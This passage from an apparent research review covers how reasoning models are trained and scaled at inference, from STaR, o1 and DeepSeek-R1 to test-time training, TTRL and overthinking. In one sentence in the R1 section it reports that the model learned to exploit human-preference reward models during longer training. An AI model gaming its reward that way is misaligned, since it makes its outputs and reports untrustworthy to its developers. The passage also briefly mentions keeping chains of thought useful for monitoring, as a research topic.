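On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best conventionally trained model had 455 million parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. Its coverage with two attempts was 27.3 percent. A model with 37 million parameters, trained with the same compute on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, reached 49.9 percent with 27 attempts. Heavily trained small models did better on all eight tasks, though on one of them their coverage was only 0.14 percent, compared with 0.07 percent for the conventionally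 trained model. They also did better after fine-tuning on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it.

These results measure coverage, and without a perfect verifier, 27 weak attempts may be less useful than two stronger ones. The tasks were simple, none of the models went through reinforcement learning, and the compute formula leaves out the memory traffic that put small models at a disadvantage in Sadhukhan and colleagues' study. The forecasts also extend to training runs about 400,000 times larger than any in the experiments. The direction of the result is plausible for tasks with a reliable check that takes little compute, but the results don't establish the exact ratio of tokens to parameters for a large reasoning model.

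### Equal-capability curves

Another way to show the trade-off is to plot training compute against inference compute and draw a line through the combinations that reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, did this with public test results during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team has proposed international limits on training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla examined whether developers could get around them by using more inference compute.

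To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. That is an increase of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. The increase in FLOP is probably smaller than the increase in tokens, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token. The data are also limited and mix models of different ages and designs.

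The curves that trade training compute against inference compute are roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, a developer can exchange one for the other over a span that is often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*. Beyond that span, each further saving in one requires more and more of the other.

The upright arm of the L represents models with too little training for the task. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models from one family lists of numbers to add. The chance of a correct sum fell exponentially with the list's length n, roughly as exp(−n/26) for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and exp(−n/364) for the largest (70 billion). The larger models did not need systematically fewer tokens for a correct answer.

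Suppose that all lists of the same length are equally hard, that every attempt takes the same number of tokens, and that checking a sum takes no compute. For 100 numbers, the smallest model needs about 44 attempts on average and the largest needs 1.3, but the smallest still uses 28 percent less compute. For 200 numbers, the smallest needs about 1,950 attempts and uses 24 times as much compute as the largest. The compute needed to use a smaller model instead of a larger one grows exponentially with the length of the list.

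The trade-off curve flattens once models have had so much training that more of it hardly reduces the inference compute they need. In the Chinchilla formula, shrinking a model from 30 billion parameters to 16.4 billion at the same loss takes 15 percent more training compute, and shrinking it further to 8.58 billion nearly doubles that compute. Reaching 4 billion would take some 600 trillion training tokens and multiply training compute by another factor of 24. Below about 3 billion parameters, the loss due to model size alone exceeds the target loss, so no amount of training text is enough.

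How much inference compute can substitute for training compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the second trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from a tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the problems were easy enough for it to solve with more tokens. But the larger model scored higher at every token budget, so the best results still required both training and inference compute.

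## Models trained to reason at length, 2022 to 2025

In early 2022, researchers usually got a language model to reason step by step by putting worked examples in its prompt. To get more out of extra inference compute, they added a vote among sampled answers, a verifier or a search procedure outside the model. They could also train a model on worked solutions, but people had to write them. By the end of 2024, developers were training models on reasoning the models had generated themselves, and the models had learned to check their work, back up and try another approach within a single chain of thought.

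### Training on the answers that check out

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, adapted expert iteration from board games to language models. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions that came with answers but no working. Each round had four steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
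2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and have the model write a chain that leads to it. Keep the chains that get there, but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the chains kept, and start the next round with the result.

| Method, with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
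| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

CommonsenseQA is a set of five-choice questions about everyday life. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0 percent on it.

In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right, so it stops improving when it stops getting new ones right. On GSM8K, the version without hints ended up with usable chains for only 25 percent of the training questions, and hints added another 0.5 percent. Sampling more varied answers would have produced more correct ones, but Zelikman and colleagues found that too many of these came from bad reasoning, and training on them made the model worse. Bad reasoning can also lead to correct answers on multiple-choice questions, since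 a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. The model also has to be good enough for the loop to start working, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was not, even on addition.

Before STaR training, GPT-J got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones, even with worked examples in the prompt. When trained without hints, it generally learned sums of each length only after it had become good at sums one digit shorter. After 16 rounds of STaR, its overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on 10,000 sums without intermediate steps.

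In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler loop, ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from the coding benchmark APPS. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, keeping at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. They left out the hints, which in early tests had produced many right answers with wrong reasoning.

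The largest model's accuracy on the MATH test rose by 6.3 points. Repeating the loop helped a little, giving 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 after three, compared with 40.3 for a single round with three times as many solutions. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell in the second. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising in both cases, so Singh and colleagues suspected the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

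They also compared the model's solutions with human ones on the same 5,000 or so problems, using one solution per problem. The model learned more from its own solutions, possibly because they are closer to what it would write anyway.

### o1 and its two charts

In February 2023, Noam Brown said it was still an open question how language models could use more inference compute. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI began to find an answer within months, when a research project called RLSlow produced its first results in mid-2023. The results convinced Pachocki that OpenAI could train reasoning models on a much larger scale, and that models trained only to predict text could develop their own ways of reasoning in writing. Pachocki and a colleague spent the night of the results at the office, trying to take in the prospect of machines smarter than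 people within their lifetimes. OpenAI did not publish the results, so this recollection from three years later is the main account of them.

OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives few details of the training method. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Through this training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was not working.

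The announcement's two charts plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, with one attempt per problem. The first plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the second against the compute used for thinking at test time, both on logarithmic compute axes. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge described the growth as more or less linear and pointed out that accuracy rose at least as much with inference compute as with training compute.

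The second chart was new evidence that developers could train a model to keep improving its answers as its chain of thought got longer. But the compute axes had no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much compute ten more points would take, or how much training a longer chain could replace.

The methods from earlier years still helped. These are the scores for single answers and for a vote among 64:

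| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA Diamond, one answer | GPQA Diamond, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers to each problem raised o1's score on the AIME math exam to 93 percent. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, voting among its answers raised its score by less than one percentage point.

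OpenAI also gave a version of o1 extra training in programming, then tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, it scored 213 points when software chose which programs to submit, while random selection would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, so the model could write gold-medal programs that the software did not reliably pick out.

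In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's for data analysis, programming and math. They did not prefer o1-preview's answers on some language tasks.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. It first trained R1-Zero, starting from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. The method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which means that an automatic check of the final answer decides the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes each training step:

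1. Take 32 questions in math, programming or logic, and sample 16 answers to each from the current model.
2. Reward each answer if it is correct, according to software that compares it with the known result or runs it against tests. A second reward is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the other answers to the same question.
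4. Adjust the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. A cap on the size of the change and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent version of the model keep this stable.

The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leaving out the format reward, a group of 16 gives:

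| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and, on an easy question, discourages a rare wrong answer just as strongly. Unlike STaR and ReST-EM, which learn only from correct answers, this method also learns from wrong ones, and it samples new answers from the updated model throughout training. An older method, PPO, uses a separate value model to judge answers, usually about as large as the model being trained. Using the group mean instead saves the memory and compute that the value model would need. But like STaR, the method learns nothing from a question that every attempt gets wrong.

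R1-Zero's single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, during which it wrote about 5.3 million answers. With a vote among 16 answers, its accuracy reached 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. If a longer chain gives the model more chances to catch a mistake, longer chains will be right more often, and training will favor them. R1-Zero increasingly rechecked its own steps and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and length both jumped, so the old limit had probably been limiting the model's performance.

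R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in stages. The AIME scores after each stage show what it gave up and regained:

| Stage | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best solutions and other material | 78.1% |
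| Reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests | 79.8% |

The third stage resembled a round of STaR and used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a since-updated survey. The last stage used learned reward models for requests that software cannot check. DeepSeek used the reward models for human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them if training went on longer.

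R1 also reversed the 2022 advice on prompting. Worked examples in the prompt consistently made its answers worse.

### Passing the reasoning on to smaller models

Once a model has learned to reason at length, developers can train other models on its chains of thought, a method called distillation. DeepSeek compared distillation with applying reinforcement learning directly to a small model, using Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, as the starting point for both. The model trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. The model fine-tuned on R1's solutions, with no reinforcement learning of its own, scored 72.6 percent.

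Singh and colleagues had already seen a milder form of this. A small PaLM 2 model improved more when they trained it on a larger model's solutions than when they ran the loop with its own solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

Distillation reduces inference compute in two ways. First, the student can be smaller than the teacher. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of the compute to write a chain of the same length. Second, the student needs fewer attempts. If training on successful solutions raises a model's success rate on a certain kind of problem from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the number of attempts it needs on average to get a correct solution falls from 100 to 2. The developer does the exploration once, during the teacher's training, and every later user benefits. The Hex network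 that learned to match a 10,000-simulation search without searching saved inference compute in the same way.

This makes the raw chains of thought valuable to competitors. OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary. Pachocki writes that the main reason was to avoid any pressure to make the reasoning presentable, so that it stayed useful for monitoring the model, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason.

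### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, three months after o1, OpenAI announced o3. The most discussed result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that give a few pairs of colored grids and require the solver to work out the rule connecting them. Earlier language models had done very badly on it. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, tested o3 at two levels of compute:

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
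|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 75.7% | about $20 |
| High compute, 172 times as much | 1,024 | 87.5% | about $3,400 |

The second cost assumes the same price per unit of compute. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates about tenfold. The extra compute halved the share of unsolved puzzles, raising the score by about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had trained the model on part of the benchmark's public training set, so not all of the improvement over earlier models came from thinking longer.

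In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later test made up of interactive games with no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that run cost about $19,000 in total and used OpenAI's own method for carrying reasoning from one request to the next. With the plain setup that ARC Prize uses to compare all models, Astra's best score was 62.7 percent, in a run that cost $26,000.

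### Does this training add new ability?

A fivefold rise in single-answer accuracy, like R1-Zero's, could mean that training taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or that it made the model succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally. Coverage can help distinguish these explanations, because a model that can solve a problem at all should eventually do so given enough attempts.

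Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every math benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming and for math problems with pictures.

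Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which the original model solves 10 percent and 2 percent of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt, average accuracy rises from 6 to 45 percent. But the trained model's coverage can never exceed 50 percent, and the original model's coverage is higher from 14 attempts on. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

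Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' coverage on math, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a guessed program would almost never pass all the tests. In a check on two AIME problems, the original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Raising the trained model's temperature to make its output as varied as the original's did not close the gap in coverage, so reduced variety accounted for only part of the loss.

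By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had clearly higher coverage than its original version at every number of attempts. Distillation trained it on R1's solutions, which could include ones the original version would hardly ever have found by sampling.

The way the reward works would explain much of this. Yue and colleagues drew eight answers per question in their own training runs. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight has a 0.8 percent chance of containing a correct answer, so the problem almost never contributes to training. Raising the group size to 32 improved coverage slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one.

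Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that ReST-EM raised coverage at every number of attempts they tested, though the gain was usually largest with a single attempt. Yue and colleagues also examined fairly short training runs. One of the programming models was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome.

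Researchers at Nvidia studied this in May 2025 with a method called ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on math, programming and science problems and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the original had failed in every attempt. Coverage rose most where the original model had been weakest. On some math tasks where the original was already strong, coverage stayed level or fell, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

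The addition experiments in STaR suggest how training could extend a model's abilities to harder problems. GPT-J could not learn five-digit sums at first because it almost never got one right. After learning shorter sums, it solved longer ones often enough to learn from them too. A training set with problems at every level of difficulty could work the same way, but if it lacked problems of medium difficulty, the model would not be able to learn the hard ones.

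The disagreement is also partly about how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so they limited their tests to a practical number of attempts. A model that goes from one success in a million to one in two has gained an ability for any practical purpose, even though its coverage with unlimited attempts would be unchanged. The loss of coverage matters most where a reliable check makes hundreds of attempts useful, as with formal proofs. Without such a check, the original model's one good answer in 500 would usually go unrecognized.

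Evidence from 2026 has not settled the question. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 150 studies and reports, still says this training may reweight solutions that the base model already supports. It warns that a higher score can mean a higher ceiling, better efficiency or just a change in how the test was run.

The base models also complicate the comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The pages also contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning. Some of what R1-Zero seemed to discover may already have been in that text.

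The newest models' results are the strongest reason to doubt a low ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, and the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems, whose solutions were not in anyone's training data. But Astra combines advances in pretraining with reinforcement learning, and Pachocki writes that better pretraining has made the models much smarter even without written reasoning. Separating their effects would require coverage curves for Astra's base model, which OpenAI has not published.

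## Training on the test problem itself, from late 2024

In 2024, developers still treated training and use as separate stages. A reasoning model such as o1 could use more compute on a hard question, but its weights were the same for every question. Test-time training changes a model's weights for a particular problem before the model answers, then usually discards the change.

### Origins in image recognition

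A network that has learned to name objects in clean photographs makes many more mistakes on blurred or noisy ones. A new test image has no label to learn from, so Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, gave the network a second task that needs none. Software turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The two tasks share the network's early layers, and ordinary training covers both. For each test image, the system then does the following:

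1. Make randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image, rotate them, and take ten training steps on predicting the angle, which changes the shared layers.
2. Name the object using the changed layers.
3. Restore the original weights.

This raised accuracy from 42.4 to 45.2 percent on video frames showing seven kinds of object. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5 to 21.6 percent, while accuracy on airplanes, for which the rotation task is less meaningful, did not improve. The method helps when a training step that improves performance on the rotation task also tends to improve object recognition. Sun and colleagues also tried keeping the changes from one image to the next, which helped much more when all the images had the same kind of damage.

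### A training set made from one puzzle

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles suit this approach because each comes with its own solved examples, usually two to seven pairs of grids. Contestants had already noticed this. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes a system that fine-tuned its model on each puzzle, which roughly tripled its accuracy and helped it win a 2023 ARC competition. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, measured what each part of such a system contributes. They first fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles, then treated each test puzzle as follows:

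1. Leave out one example at a time. From examples A, B, C and D, one training task shows A, B and C and asks for the output of D, another shows A, B and D and asks for C, and so on. Changing the order of the examples gives more tasks.
2. Flip or rotate the grids or swap their colors, in the same way throughout a task, so that the underlying rule survives. Keep at most 250 tasks.
3. Fit a small set of added weights to these tasks, leaving the original weights frozen.
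4. Solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle and undo the transformation on each answer.
5. Vote in two rounds, first among the answers from each kind of transformation and then among the winners. Submit the top two, since ARC allows two attempts.

The added weights use a method called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of weights and trains only the thin ones. For a large matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 64 contain 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3 percent as many as the original.

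On the 400 public validation puzzles, training and voting together raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. The method scored 53.0 percent when applied to a stronger model from BARC, another team's system, and adding BARC's program-writing component raised this to 61.9 percent. People average 60.2 percent on these puzzles, and o1-preview scored 21.0 percent. The combined system scored lower on a hidden set of puzzles, at 47.5 percent.

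Akyürek and colleagues removed one part at a time from a 1-billion-parameter version and tested it on 80 puzzles. They print some of the totals as percentages, but the drops they report fit only if the totals are numbers of puzzles:

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| One set of added weights shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single pairs, with no other examples shown | 18 |
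| No transformed training tasks | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

Leaving one pair out makes the model practice working out a rule from examples, as the real puzzle requires, whereas training on single pairs teaches it those particular answers.

The method also raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, from 50.5 to 57.8 percent with ten examples per task. The gains were largest on tasks with a strict pattern, such as matching parentheses. On evaluating logical expressions step by step, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent. The models in these experiments answered without a chain of thought.

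### What happened to ARC

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls test-time training a dominant approach among language-model entries to that year's contest. CompressARC, an extreme case from 2025, had no pretraining and trained a network from scratch on each puzzle. It solved roughly 20 to 34 percent of ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

OpenAI's o3 had passed all these scores by December 2024. It then solved only 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, and the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24.03 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 percent in results released on December 4, 2026, with a winning score of 91.25 percent, and credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Every leading model scored below 1 percent at its launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had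 scored 100 percent with a special setup.

### Using the vote as the reward

Most questions come with neither solved examples nor an automatic check. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the model's own majority vote instead. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method then uses 32 of the answers to update the model's weights, much as in R1's training. Zuo and colleagues trained on all the questions in a benchmark together and kept the weight changes throughout, so the method adapts a model to a set of problems rather than to a single one.

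| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Some of the largest gains may have little to do with mathematics and may come partly from learning to finish answers within the token limit. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 percent of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut the average to 624. The limit is less likely to explain the gain for a reasoning model distilled from R1, which improved from 51.7 to 69.2 percent on AIME with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

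A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than those votes were at the start. On AMC problems, the small Qwen model's single answers ended up scoring, on average, more than 20 points higher than its original majority vote among 16 answers. The model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from questions where the majority is right can improve its answers to the others, and each new vote then supplies better labels. Consistent with this explanation, the accuracy of the vote rose during training, and training on one benchmark also improved scores on others.

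Zuo and colleagues add a second explanation, called a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37 percent of questions, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, the other wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

Even when most of the rewards are correct, training can push the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose that two of ten answers are 7, one is the correct 12, and the other seven are all different. The label is 7 because it is the most common answer, and seven of the ten rewards are correct. R1's formula gives each answer of 7 an advantage of +2 and every other answer, including 12, an advantage of −0.5. Training on this question therefore makes the wrong answer more likely, so any improvement has to come from what the model learns on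 other questions.

### Reinforcing a wrong majority

Without that help, training reinforces the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and takes a larger share of the vote in each round. Ordinary voting returns the same wrong answer but leaves the model unchanged. Test-time reinforcement learning can also remove the minority of correct answers that a better verifier might have found.

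The risk is greatest on hard questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained the small Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Some runs on AIME failed completely because the temperature or batch size was poorly chosen.

The proposed remedies set stricter conditions for accepting an answer as the label. *Tool Verification* checks answers with external tools before counting them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. But this method would still reward a systematic mistake that drew strong agreement. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), the lack of a formal account of when such labels are reliable is still an obstacle to designing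 these methods.

### Practicing on variants of one theorem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, avoids false rewards because the proof checker Lean verifies every proof. Its network has 3 billion parameters, proposes proof steps and guides a tree search like AlphaZero's (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). But like STaR, AlphaProof learns nothing from a theorem if every proof attempt fails.

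For such a theorem, a Gemini language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove the variants along with the original, and trains on its successes. It can learn from the easier variants before it can solve the original.

The table compares this with search alone. The budgets are averages per problem, and a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

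| Method | Compute per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase in compute added four or five points, whether it went into search or training. The table has no result for search alone with 50 TPU days, so it doesn't show how much of the later gain needed changes to the weights. At the largest budget, 500 TPU days per problem, 160 problems would use as much compute as AlphaProof's entire main reinforcement learning run.

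At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. DeepMind's geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

### Training on one open problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) used the approach to look for new results. The method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a single problem for 50 steps, with 512 attempted solutions per step, for about $500. It needs problems where software can give each solution a graded score, such as a program's speed, so that an attempt can earn a better reward without solving the problem outright.

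Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one exceptional solution. TTT-Discover therefore calculates the advantage of a solution with reward R as

advantage = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and β = 2, the advantages are −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46. Only the best solution is reinforced, even though the second best is also above average. The method also saves earlier solutions and starts new attempts from promising ones. It picks them with a formula like AlphaGo Zero's, but judges a starting point by the best result it has led to instead of the average.

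Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with the best of 25,600 independent attempts, the same number of samples from the same model:

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
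| Program for a graphics chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The first two rows list bounds on mathematical constants, which anyone can verify by evaluating the function that the system found. On the Erdős problem, plain sampling also beat the previous record and achieved about three eighths of the total improvement. On the chip program, plain sampling fell far short of the best human. TTT-Discover missed the record on the second problem and did not significantly beat the best human entry in another chip-programming contest.

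An experiment on the chip program separates the effect of training from that of reusing solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the times themselves, so the first differs slightly from the one above.

| Weights updated | Earlier solutions reused | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes | No | 5,274 |
| No | No | 5,352 |

Updating the weights barely helped when every attempt started from scratch. Combined with reuse, it produced a program that beat the best human one, which reuse alone did not. The special advantage formula also mattered, since reuse combined with training on the average reward gave 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than reuse with no training.

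Training on reward alone can also make a model's attempts too similar. *CURIO* (October 2026), a follow-up, adds a curiosity signal and reports more varied programs than TTT-Discover on the Erdős problem and a circle-packing problem, at every stage shown.

### The cost of an update

By the rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 operations per active parameter. Training on that token with LoRA takes about 4 more, 2 forward and 2 backward, because LoRA doesn't update the frozen weights. Sampling and training together therefore take about three times as much arithmetic as sampling alone, so at equal compute, best-of-n would get about 77,000 attempts instead of 25,600. The difference in running time is smaller, since chips process finished text far more efficiently than they generate it.

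The larger share of the compute usually goes to generating enough samples to learn anything. On AIME, Zuo and colleagues' settings imply 80 rounds of 64 answers, or 5,120 answers per question, while a single vote needs only 64. Training on that many samples makes sense when further samples from the fixed model would almost never succeed, because training can make a one-in-a-million solution more likely as the attempts go on.

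Few requests to a deployed service justify training on the problem itself. Training steps have to run one after another while the user waits, and most requests lack solved examples or a reliable score to train on. A service also saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which is harder when each problem has its own weights, even if these are small LoRA additions. The developer's safety tests apply to the weights it released, not to versions that change with every request.

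Putting examples in the prompt provides much of the benefit with less compute. On BIG-Bench Hard, showing Llama the ten examples raised its accuracy by 9.6 points without any training, and training on the same examples then added a smaller gain.

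## Thought length, overthinking and effort settings, from 2025

By early 2025, OpenAI had shown that o1's accuracy rose with the compute it used for thinking, and R1-Zero's answers had become both longer and more accurate during training. But when researchers compared a trained model's answers by length, the longer ones tended to be less accurate. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers were significantly longer than right ones in all four combinations of model and dataset.

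### Why length and error go together

A model usually writes more on hard problems, and it also gets more of them wrong. Suppose it behaves like this on two problems:

| Problem | Usual length | Accuracy | Accuracy at twice the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 tokens | 90% | 92% |
| Hard | 12,000 tokens | 30% | 40% |

A plot of its ordinary answers would show accuracy falling from 90 to 30 percent as length rises, although extra reasoning helps on both problems. The same effect may explain a result in *Know When to Stop* (2026), which sorts 960 answers to AIME 2024 problems by length, finds that accuracy drops sharply as length rises, and infers that the extra computation is largely unproductive. The sorting mixes all 30 problems, so the longest answers probably come mainly from the hardest ones.

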